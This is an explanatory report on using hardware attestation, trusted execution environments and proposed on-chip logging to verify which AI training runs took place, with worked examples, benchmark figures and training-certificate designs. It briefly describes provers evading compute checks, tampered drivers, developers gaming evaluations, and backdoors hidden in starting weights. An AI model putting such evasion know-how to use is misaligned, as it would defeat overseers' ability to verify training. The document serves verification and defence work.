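# Hardware attestation and on-chip logging as evidence of which AI training runs took place

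## What would it mean to prove which training run took place?

Hardware attestation and on-chip logging are two ways to get evidence about AI training from the chips that perform it. In attestation, a chip produces a signed report about the software it has loaded. On-chip logging, which so far exists mostly as proposals, would have the chip keep records of the training itself. Both are meant to help people outside a company check its claims about which data and code went into a model and how much computation the training took. Outsiders currently have very few ways to do this.

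### Training, weights and checkpoints

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training sets these weights in steps. In each step, the system runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error (together these changes form the gradient), and adjusts the weights. Large runs repeat this step thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Before the run, the developer chooses settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment and the seed for the random numbers. The system periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that training can resume from there after a crash.

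Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining produces a raw model that predicts text. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the pretraining loss measures how well this raw model compresses text. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

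A large model's weights do not fit into the memory of one accelerator, a chip built for AI's matrix calculations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), one of the main proposals for on-chip logging, describes how developers usually split the weights into shards of millions or billions of values each and place one shard on each chip. The chips exchange results over fast links and update their shards after every step, so at any moment each chip's memory holds a current shard of the unfinished model. A copy of that shard, taken at random, is a trace of the run that produced it. The trace alone is useless to an inspector, who does not know the other shards or how many there are.

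Computation is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Shavit puts the Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 3,200 H100s a year. A real run would need more chips or more time, because chips do not reach full speed in practice.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file or a region of memory. The same content always gives the same hash, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a training file or a weight shard today without revealing the content. If an inspector demands the original a year later, the inspector can hash the file it receives and detect any substitution.

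A digital signature proves who issued a message. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a claim is true. A developer can hash a dataset it never trained on and sign a false statement about it. Much of the difficulty in this field arises because showing that the chips processed a file is harder than showing that the file existed. Remote attestation helps somewhat, because the signing key is stored in the chip, where the developer can't extract it if the design is secure.

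### The prover and the verifier

The prover is the party that runs the chips and makes the claim, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, borrows these terms from computer security. The prover may be a company facing its regulator, or a state facing another state or an international body. As an example of verification between states, Shavit points to the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine missiles at random because it gained the same certainty about American ones.

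Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This is a weaker opponent than one willing to be caught. A covert prover cannot turn inspectors away, because refusal would look like guilt. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, and Baker and colleagues compare it to nuclear inspections. A high chance of discovering a violation some weeks later is enough to deter such a prover, so the verifier does not have to stop the violation while it happens. If a state is ready to abandon an agreement openly, the same system can at best give a warning.

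A covert prover can still be highly capable, however. Shavit wants the system to withstand government hacking groups that attack hardware, software and supply chains. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also plan for well-resourced states. A mechanism that stops a company from deceiving its regulator may therefore fail between rival powers, even though the company and the state both count as covert provers.

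Even an honest prover needs to keep its training data, weights and hyperparameters secret, because they are valuable to rivals. The verifier must therefore learn whether a statement is true while learning as little else as possible, which is why nearly every proposal uses hashes.

### Why certify the process

Examining the finished model would be simpler than establishing its training history, and for some purposes it is enough, but it has limits. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might recognise when someone is testing its public product and doctor the answers, and that such tests miss models the developer never releases. They add that behaviour alone does not show whether a model is open to misuse because its safeguards fell short or because someone removed them by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small dataset.

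A deeper reason is that nobody can yet tell from a model's weights, with confidence, what goals it would pursue in a situation that no test has covered. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on any input, but that doesn't solve this problem. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can look inside it. When they can't see inside it well, careful training matters more. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that evaluations might remain unable to measure many important properties of AI systems, even after engineers had solved the problem of securely testing the right model. If two models pass the same tests but would act differently elsewhere, the cause lies in how their developers made them, and a record of that process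 may show a difference that inspecting the weights does not.

A certificate for the training process is useful only to the extent that we know which processes produce good models, and we know little about that. Shavit concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the scale of its training. Baker and colleagues say that even a perfectly verified limit on training operations needs a separate analysis to establish whether the limit addresses the danger. A developer could follow its declared recipe exactly and still produce a model with goals that nobody intended. Hardware evidence can only help establish whether the declared recipe is the one that ran.

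### Data, code, compute and completeness

"We trained this model as we said" contains several claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

A data claim states which files the model learned from. Hashes can establish which files are meant, but the verifier also needs evidence linking those files to the resulting weights. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computation. This gap matters because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

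A code claim covers the program and its settings: the model's structure, the algorithm that updates the weights, and the hyperparameters. A signed report of the loaded software is natural evidence for such a claim. But the same program can train on any data, so a verifier who has confirmed every line of code may still know nothing about what the model learned.

A verifier can check the claim about compute by counting chips and hours, without seeing any content, or by calculating the figure from the model's structure and the quantity of data. The two methods are independent, so comparing their results is a useful check. Many conceivable rules would require verifying several claims at once. Shavit gives the example of a rule that bars a model from exceeding a set score on chosen tests if it has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code.

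All these claims concern a run that the prover has declared, so there is something to examine, and an honest prover wants to supply the evidence. A completeness claim, that no other training took place, concerns everything the prover did not declare. Even a rigorous proof of a declared run does not rule out a second run in the next building. Baker and colleagues build their framework around this division. The verifier checks declared uses of computing power, and must also establish that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that no hidden data centres or scattered stocks of chips exist. Baker and colleagues add that a cheating prover will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch it, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

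A training run that did not happen leaves no direct evidence, so Shavit proposes proving the absence of a forbidden run partly by proving which runs did occur. Scher and Thiergart describe the resulting bookkeeping as compute accounting, in which the prover registers what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and both then check whether enough chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

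Suppose a prover owns 10,000 H100s and the verifier looks at 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. If the verifier confirms declared work for 95% of them, 15,000 remain unexplained. By Shavit's figures, GPT-3, the OpenAI model from 2020, took about 3,640 H100-days, so four such runs would fit in the remainder. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs more than a million chip-days and would not fit. A completeness claim therefore covers only runs above some minimum size, and it fails if the prover actually owns 20,000 chips.

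### Two announcements from late 2026

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. This is a claim about the compute used to train declared models, but it doesn't specify which of them took under 10^26 operations.

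Their guesses rest on little evidence. In the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir_Nesov recalled putting the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3×10^26 operations, or roughly 50,000 H100s' worth of computing, partly on the basis of what Anthropic probably earns from serving them. After Kaplan's article, Nesov halved the number of chips and, among other changes, assumed that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which alters how many operations the same chip delivers. Nesov adjusted the estimate to fit the claim, and nothing in the estimate could have tested whether the claim was true.

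Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total doesn't show how much computation went into any single model. If, very roughly, an H100 costs $3 an hour and training reaches a third of its peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $250 million, a fortieth of that quarter's spending. The total would look much the same if the run had used three times as much computation. The loss curve that Kaplan published with the article does not help either, because a better algorithm can reach the same loss with less computation. To back the claim, Anthropic would have to name the models and show which chips were used to train each one and for how long. It would also need a rule for what to count when a new model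 continues the training of an old one, as Nesov suspects several do.

backslashN called the figure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since a strong model that needs fewer chips is easier to train unobserved. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require. Either way, if the requirement falls, a verifier can safely leave fewer chip-hours unexplained.

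The other announcement, on 30 November, was that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the delay (reposted on LessWrong by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

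A company that says it did not pretrain its next model during a particular few weeks is making a completeness claim, and an outsider can check almost none of it. The outsider cannot tell from the model's release date when training began. The data centres would probably stay busy too, because chips that are not pretraining the next model have plenty of other work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that has deliberately slowed down, which uses 51% of its computing power to serve customers and still puts 20% into research on more capable models.

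Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every workload with its chip-hours, its type, and the model and data involved, for auditors to examine. They say the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat, but they think extra measures could bring the error down to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, it would equal a little under $280 million of Anthropic's spending over six weeks, enough for one whole run of 10^26 operations at the rough prices above. Nesov guesses that the delayed run will be about fifteen times larger. A run that size would be hard to hide within the 6%, but a slow start to it would not be.

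For now, outsiders check a lab's claims by getting access to its internal data. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators who would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and would verify figures such as its allocation of compute. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, saw internal data that outsiders could not otherwise have obtained, and it published its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to trust that the records it saw were genuine and complete. A record signed inside the accelerator would shift part of that trust to the chip's design and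 its secret key.

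## What does a signed report from an AI chip prove?

Chip makers designed signed reports for companies that rent computers in someone else's data centre and want to keep their data and models secret from its operators. Someone verifying training runs can use the same reports, but they are of limited use because those customers need to know whether a machine is safe to use, not what it did last month.

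### The protected environment

The operator of an ordinary rented server can read everything on it, because the operator controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by isolating code and data in a part of the processor that the operator cannot look into. Chip makers call the commercial use of TEEs confidential computing. In the versions that matter most for AI, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, the TEE protects a whole virtual machine. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that the processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate temporary key, and that the design assumes the hypervisor, the administrators and any attached devices may be hostile.

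TEEs used to treat accelerators as untrusted devices, which made TEEs of little use for training large models. NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, was the first commercial product to include the accelerator in the TEE. The virtual machine and the GPU set up shared secret keys, and everything that passes between them travels encrypted through memory that the operator can see but not decipher. Inside the GPU, a firewall blocks direct outside access to most of the memory (Gu and colleagues give 90% as an example). The data there stays unencrypted because NVIDIA, in its 2023 white paper on the H100, considers memory in the same package as the processor safe from common physical tools. The GPU's memory is wiped before the GPU is reassigned from one virtual machine to another.

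Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Gu and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, pieced together how the system works from patents, presentations and experiments with its one open-source component, and in places could offer only informed guesses. For example, NVIDIA's patents assign the job of producing the signed report to one security processor on the chip, while a presentation assigns it to another. In *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) see this as a general weakness of TEEs, which are faster and easier to use than computing on encrypted data, but whose security depends on trusting the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously.

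### One attestation, step by step

Remote attestation on an H100 relies on a pair of keys that NVIDIA gives each chip in the factory. NVIDIA burns the chip's secret key into fuses, circuit elements that keep their state permanently. The company keeps the public key and says it destroys all other copies of the secret one. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip. All the later steps depend on this root of trust, so anyone who obtained a chip's secret key could sign false reports that appear to come from that chip.

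Whenever the GPU starts, it goes through secure boot. A small security processor checks each piece of firmware, the built-in software that runs the GPU's own controllers, and loads it only if it carries NVIDIA's signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company's newer white paper, adds that the hardware then prevents any change to the firmware until the next reset. But firmware with a valid signature may have a known flaw, or NVIDIA may have withdrawn it, and whoever controls the server can change the GPU's security settings. The chip therefore also takes measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings.

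Next, the driver, which the virtual machine uses to control the GPU, sets up the encrypted session. The party that wants evidence sends a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, and the GPU signs a report containing this number and the measurements. Without the number, a prover could save a good report, load different firmware, and then hand over the old report.

The GPU signs the report with a separate attestation key, which it generates at every full reset, and uses its factory key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. The verifier checks the report's signature against the attestation key, the attestation key's certificate against the factory key, and the further certificates that link the factory key to NVIDIA's root certificate, which the verifier already holds. It also checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of these certificates.

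Finally, the verifier checks the measurements against reference values published by NVIDIA, which are the hashes that each approved version of the firmware and driver should produce. NVIDIA expects most users to leave all these checks to its Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token with the results. The service stores each random number for 24 hours so that nobody can submit the same report twice. A site with no internet connection can run the checks locally, but its revocation list may be outdated.

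Someone still has to decide which software hashes to accept. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, which writes industry standards for hardware security, explains that a hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. A matching hash proves that the GPU loaded the firmware NVIDIA released under that version number, but not that the firmware behaves as NVIDIA claims.

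### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

A GPU's report does not cover the virtual machine that controls the GPU. Intel (2026) tells its customers that attesting only the GPU is not a complete solution, because the virtual machine manages the data and the encrypted channel. The verifier also needs a report from the main processor, the CPU. On an Intel CPU with TDX, that report contains hashes of Intel's own TDX software, of the virtual machine's firmware, and of software that loads later, such as the core of the operating system. It also has a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill with any data.

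Intel's Trust Authority service can handle the CPU and GPU reports together. It checks the CPU report, forwards the GPU report to NVIDIA's service and returns one token with both sets of results. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel's optional local checker also depends on NVIDIA for its reference values.

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes an attempt to use this on rented machines. CENSUS, a security firm in Athens, had early access to Google Cloud servers with H100s and Intel processors. Intel's combined method did not work there because of compatibility problems, so the testers joined the two reports by hand:

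1. The client sent a random number to a program in the virtual machine. The program created a new certificate and put the random number and a hash of the certificate into the free field of the CPU report.
2. The client checked the CPU report against known good values, and checked that the hash matched the certificate it had received.
3. The client opened an encrypted connection that only the holder of that certificate's secret key could answer, so it knew it had reached the virtual machine it had just verified.
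4. Over this connection, the program confirmed that the GPU was in protected mode, ran the GPU attestation and returned NVIDIA's token, which the client then checked.

NVIDIA's token doesn't identify the virtual machine that the GPU is attached to. The client could trust that the two reports belonged together only because it had already verified the software that fetched the second one.

This makes the driver a weak point. CENSUS found that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loaded but not the driver itself, and a tampered driver could interfere with the encrypted session. Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU side, through extra mechanisms that check the operating system's files. CENSUS reproduced some of the expected hashes there exactly but could not explain all of them. Google's tool reproduced the hash of the virtual machine's firmware, but Google did not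 publish the source code. Intel offered no way to rebuild its TDX software from source and compare the result. For these parts, a verifier could confirm that the usual software was running but not learn what it does. CENSUS also found an apparently innocent bug in Intel's service and advised clients to compare every token with the original report instead of relying on the service's verdict.

Combining reports has since become more routine. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026), an early draft of a standard from Intel, defines a common token for combined reports on Microsoft's cloud. Google Cloud has a programming interface that accepts reports from single GPUs, groups of GPUs and the switches that connect them.

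### What is in the report, and what is missing

NVIDIA's verification software turns the raw report into a list of named results. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* sets out the current version, 3.0, which has an overall verdict for the request and 31 fields for each GPU. They fall into a few groups:

- Identity: the hardware model, a unique number for the chip, the firmware maker's number and, optionally, identifiers for the GPU's connections to the switches.
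- Software: the version numbers of the driver and the start-up firmware, and whether the measurements match the reference values.
- State: whether secure boot is on, and whether the GPU's debugging facilities are on.
- Freshness: the verifier's random number, and whether the number in the report matches it.
- Paperwork: whether the signatures are valid, whether any certificate has expired or lost its validity, and whether the verifier could fetch and read the right reference files.

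About two thirds of the 31 fields concern the paperwork, and none of the 31 concerns the work the GPU performed. The table compares what a verifier of a training run would like to know with what a valid GPU report proves.

| What the verifier wants to know | Does the GPU report settle it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA chip? | Yes, if its factory key is still secret | The certificates lead back to NVIDIA |
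| Which firmware did it load? | Yes | The measurements match the reference values |
| Which driver controls it? | Partly | The report gives the version, but only the CPU side can show that nobody altered the driver |
| Is it in protected mode? | Largely | Gu and colleagues say that the signed report includes the security settings; CENSUS had its software check the mode separately |
| Which kernels ran on it? | No | Kernels are the customer's code and load after the attestation |
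| Which data did they process? | No | The data arrives later, over the encrypted channel |
| For how long, and how many operations? | No | The report has no clock or counter of work |
| Were other chips part of the same run? | No | No field links a GPU to a training run |

Suppose a developer has two identical servers, trains a model on one for a month and leaves the other idle. If a verifier then requests a report from each, the reports will differ only in the chips' identifying numbers and the random number the verifier sent.

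The GPU's own record of its activity would help a verifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. But NVIDIA switches off its performance counters in protected mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is computing. A verifier who relies on protected mode to make the signed report useful therefore loses the most direct measure of the work. NVIDIA's developer mode leaves the counters on, but it is meant for tuning software, and a customer with secrets would avoid it.

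A signed report also describes the GPU at only one moment. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, though a verifier can request another report at any time. The design also gives a little evidence about the time between reports. The GPU loses its session keys when it resets, and it will not start a new session without a reset that also wipes its memory. If a virtual machine's session still works, its GPU has therefore not been moved elsewhere since the session began. If the verifier has checked the software in that virtual machine, a log kept there could in principle show how long the GPU stayed with it, but not whether the GPU was busy.

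Evidence about the kernels and the data also comes through the virtual machine, because the CPU's report can include hashes of the training program and its inputs. The GPU's report then supports the CPU's by showing that the program sent its work to a genuine GPU in a known state.

### From one GPU to a rack

By August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper described two ways to protect a group of GPUs with confidential computing. Ansari's April 2026 survey still says that confidential computing on GPUs does not support work on several GPUs at once, and it therefore judges TEEs better suited to small checks on single GPUs than to whole training runs. Ansari took the claim from an earlier paper, and it was once correct. In April 2025 CENSUS found that the driver did not yet allow protected transfers between GPUs, and Gu and colleagues reported the same restriction on the H100 that July.

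In the Hopper version, one protected virtual machine takes over a server's eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA says the attestation also covers the switches. In this mode, the GPUs exchange data unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, which improves speed but means the protection depends on nobody tapping the connections inside the server. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic too, again for up to eight GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the procedure and fields for one GPU are the same on both generations. Intel's documentation from June 2026 includes a sample token from Blackwell GPUs that had passed attestation together.

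NVIDIA says its newest generation, Rubin, includes a rack with protection across all its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, the Vera Rubin NVL72, and that this rack is in full production. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale system to offer such protection across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. For now, these are mostly the maker's descriptions. The largest attested group with a public procedure, a sample report and measurements by outsiders appears to be eight GPUs in one server.

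Ansari's wider doubt still holds after the correction. The 3,200 H100s that could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year would fill 400 eight-GPU servers. Each server would produce its own valid set of reports, but these would not show that the 400 servers had worked on the same model, or on any model. The software that coordinates the run would have to provide that evidence, and the verifier would have to attest that software too.

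Accelerators from makers other than NVIDIA have much less public documentation. The Trusted Computing Group says that newer accelerators support the protocol that NVIDIA uses to set up its encrypted sessions. In its account of supercomputers with thousands of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for its own data centres, the operator uses attestation mainly to decide whether a machine is fit for service. Customers may see a few of the results, such as a serial number and a software version. The group notes that customers are safer from collusion when the chip's maker and the cloud operator are different companies. Google is both for TPUs, so a report on its own training would depend on its own signature. Researchers have also built prototypes for other kinds of accelerator, and Gu and colleagues note that researchers can usually change that hardware more freely than NVIDIA's GPUs.

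False alarms are also a problem in large clusters. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a supercomputer has almost no spare parts, and that one false alarm can condemn hardware worth millions. A verifier collecting thousands of reports would see some fail every week for innocent reasons, and would need an agreed way to tell these failures from cheating.

### What protected mode costs

Protected mode barely changes the GPU's calculation and memory speeds, because the chip works on unencrypted data internally. The slowdown comes when data or commands enter or leave the GPU. On the H100, NVIDIA says the encrypted link between CPU and GPU carries about 4 GB per second, limited by how fast the CPU can encrypt.

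The most careful recent measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid used one server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran every test twice, with protection on and off, and kept the disks, model files and GPUs the same. They also restarted the server between runs, because an early test without a restart had shown a slowdown of 16% when the true figure was 2%. They did not measure how long attestation takes, and they assumed the system was secure. Both work at Confidential.ai, a company whose name suggests it would benefit from low slowdown figures, but they report the bad results along with the good ones.

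| Test | GPUs | Slowdown in protected mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 8-billion-weight model, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Inference, 72-billion-weight model, improved software | 1 | About 1%, worst case 6.5% |
| Inference, 229-billion-weight model, long answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| Inference, 229-billion-weight model, long answers | 8 | About 3% |
| Inference, 229-billion-weight model, short answers | 8 | 14% |
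| Training, 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| Training, 41-billion-weight model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |
| Training, 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |

In inference, which means running a finished model for its users, most of the spread comes from the software. Protected mode adds about 12 millionths of a second each time the CPU hands the GPU a piece of work. In an artificial test that imitated a language model, the CPU handed over about 180 pieces for each step of output, and the step took 2.4 times as long as without protection. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the pieces into one, the slowdown shrank to 4%. The 34–39% loss in the table has a related cause. The standard software copies each new word back from the GPU while the GPU works on the next one, but in protected mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. A change to the software removed almost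 all of this loss.

Less of the slowdown in training can be fixed. The GPUs in a server constantly exchange partial results, and in direct tests encryption reduced the speed of NVLink, the connection between them, by 11–18%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to this traffic and don't expect software to remove it. Their 24% slowdown for 8-bit numbers may reflect this particular setup more than 8-bit training in general, because even with protection off, training was slower with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, and the smaller format is meant to be faster.

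All of these figures come from a single server, and public measurements of protected training across several servers are hard to find. Normally a GPU sends data straight to the network card, but in protected mode the data has to go through the CPUs at both ends. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carried between 3.5 and 10 GB per second, compared with about 50 without protection. As a rough estimate, suppose that several servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-weight model and average their gradients after every step. Each GPU would have to send at least its own share of the gradient, about 10 GB, which would take one to three seconds. A step takes about 14 seconds, so this would add another 7–20% if nothing else could happen during the transfer. With the largest models, a single copy is spread over many servers that exchange data far more often, so the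 slowdown could be much larger. A newer standard lets GPUs and network cards join the protected environment directly and would remove the detour, but in mid-2026 it was not yet available on the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested. For the Rubin racks, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the speed of unencrypted operation.

If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $250 million, even the single server's 11–13% overhead would add roughly $30 million. A developer that trains on its own chips has no outside operator to hide its data from, so it would get little for this money except the evidence.

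## How can attestation be extended to the data, the code and the finished model?

An attestation report covers only the software that a machine has loaded, so that software has to record the training run. It produces a training certificate, which is a list of hashes of the run's input files and the resulting weights, signed with a key that a verifier can trace back to the chip.

### From a measured machine to a set of weights

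Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model in a protected virtual machine with an attested GPU. The process could run like this:

1. The CPU measures the virtual machine as it starts. Software that loads early measures what loads later, including the training program.
2. The training program checks the GPU's report. It then creates a new signing key that never leaves protected memory, and puts a hash of the matching public key into the free field of the CPU's report.
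3. The program loads the starting weights, the settings and the training data, and hashes each of them.
4. The program trains the model.
5. The program hashes the final weights before they leave the virtual machine, and signs the full list of hashes.

*Part II* of a series on hardware that could back promises about AI development (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the schemes of two start-ups in much the same way. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a session key signs any data or code that arrives later.

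A verifier checks the signature on the list, finds the hash of the signing key in the CPU's report, and verifies that report as usual. It also compares the hash of the training program with the hash of a version whose code it has read. It can then ask the developer for any file on the list and check that the file's hash matches the listed one.

The third step is easy to get wrong, because the disk is outside the protected environment and the developer controls it. If the program hashes a file and later reads it again for training, the file may have changed in between. The program therefore has to hash the copy it will use. If a dataset is too large to fit into memory, the program must hash it in pieces and check each piece again as it loads.

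The certificate also ties the weights to the data only through the program. A program that hashed one dataset and trained on another would produce an equally valid signature, so somebody has to read the code and confirm that it trains on the files it hashed and nothing else.

### An example certificate, line by line

In this hypothetical example, the developer uses one H100 to fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights on 40,000 customer-service conversations, and hands over the certificate below. The numbers are invented but consistent with one another.

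| Line | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Intel CPU with TDX, approved firmware | The CPU measured it |
| GPU | H100, approved firmware | The GPU measured it |
| Training program | Hash 7c1e… | The CPU's report covers it |
| Signing key | Hash 04ab… | The program created the key, and the CPU signed its hash |
| Starting weights | Hash e92f… | The program hashed the file |
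| Settings | Hash 5d30… | The program hashed the file |
| Training data | Hash b816…, 40,000 documents | The program hashed and counted them |
| Description of the data | "Customer conversations, used with permission" | The developer declared it |
| Training steps | 1,875 | The program counted them |
| Compute | 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP | The training library estimated it |
| Time | 09:10 to 11:50 | The virtual machine's clock, which may take the time from outside |
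| Final weights | Hash 21d9… | The program hashed them |
| Intended use | "Answering customers' questions" | The developer declared it |

The hardware attests only to the machine, the software on it and the signing key. Every line about the training depends on a program that the hardware has identified, so those lines are only as reliable as the review of that program's code. The description and intended use carry the same signature, but they are just what the developer typed into a form. A reader who sees one valid signature under the whole list could easily miss these differences, so a good certificate format would mark them.

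Some of the program's entries are weaker than they look. The compute figure is an estimate that the Transformers library calculates from the size of the model and the amount of text, without counting operations. The figure is at least possible, since an H100 at full speed could perform about 9.6 × 10^18 operations in the stated time. The settings line is only a hash, so a verifier needs the settings file to learn the size of the training steps. The certificate also does not cover the history of the starting weights. If someone had planted a hidden behaviour in them earlier, the certificate would be accurate and the finished model would probably still have the behaviour.

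The certificate also covers training only up to the final weights. Later fine-tuning produces weights with a different hash and no certificate. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that a provider could have one model audited and then deploy another without users noticing. To confirm which model people actually use, a verifier has to check that the server answering them has loaded the weights with the hash listed in the certificate.

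### Who stands behind the signature

Existing systems produce fairly similar lists. They differ in whom the verifier has to trust for the lines about training.

In AICert, an open-source tool by the start-up Mithril Security, that party is the cloud provider. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with registers that keep a running record of measurements. The TPM hashes each new measurement together with the register's old value, so the final value depends on all the measurements and their order. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, the registers first collect hashes of the software that loads as the machine starts. AICert then puts the hashes of the inputs into register 14 and, after training, the hashes of the outputs into register 8. Its checking tool compares the software measurements with known values, but users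 have to compare the input and output hashes by hand because these differ in every run.

AICert uses a virtual TPM run by the cloud provider, and Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* states that users must trust this provider. That is reasonable for a small company that rents a machine from Microsoft's cloud, but the attestation would be worthless if a developer trained in its own data centre, because the developer would then control the component that signs the evidence.

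AICert, built by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, was also a proof of concept. Aguirre and Millet, writing for the two organisations, report that as of July 2024 it supported only fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud, and that no third party had audited it. They are less careful when they write that a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off), although they concede that the project had yet to address poisoned data. Millet likewise promises in *AICert v1.0* that developers can prove they used no copyrighted data. According to the more accurate technical overview, AICert certifies that a specific piece of code ran on some data, and someone has to examine the code and data separately.

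A TEE requires trust in the chip maker instead of the cloud provider. EQTY Lab (2024) announced a TEE-based system, Verifiable Compute, which runs on Intel processors with TDX and on NVIDIA's H100 and H200. The company says it records all the data and code that a training run uses. Its main public demonstration is a pipeline for MindEye 2, a research model that works with brain scans. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk given after joining the company, Morrison described how an auditor could follow the pipeline from training to benchmark results without seeing the data or the model. Morrison said the overhead was 10% of the computation but did not explain how the company measured it.

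EQTY's later announcements contain little about training. EQTY Lab (2025) reported that the system ran on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and claimed it was more than 400,000 times faster than unnamed "conventional methods". The product that EQTY Lab (2026) launched in March supervises AI agents while they work.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a research prototype from Intel, deals with the missing history of the starting weights. It runs a small program beside each stage of a model's development, from preparing the data to deployment. The program hashes whatever enters and leaves the stage and signs the record with a key from the TEE. It also puts a hash of each input's certificate into the new certificate, so a verifier can trace a deployed model back, stage by stage, to the original datasets. The certificates go into a public log, where anyone with permission can add entries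 but nobody can remove one undetected. Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. They report a training overhead below 8% in preliminary tests. The prototype attests only the CPU side, and they leave GPUs and training on several machines to future work.

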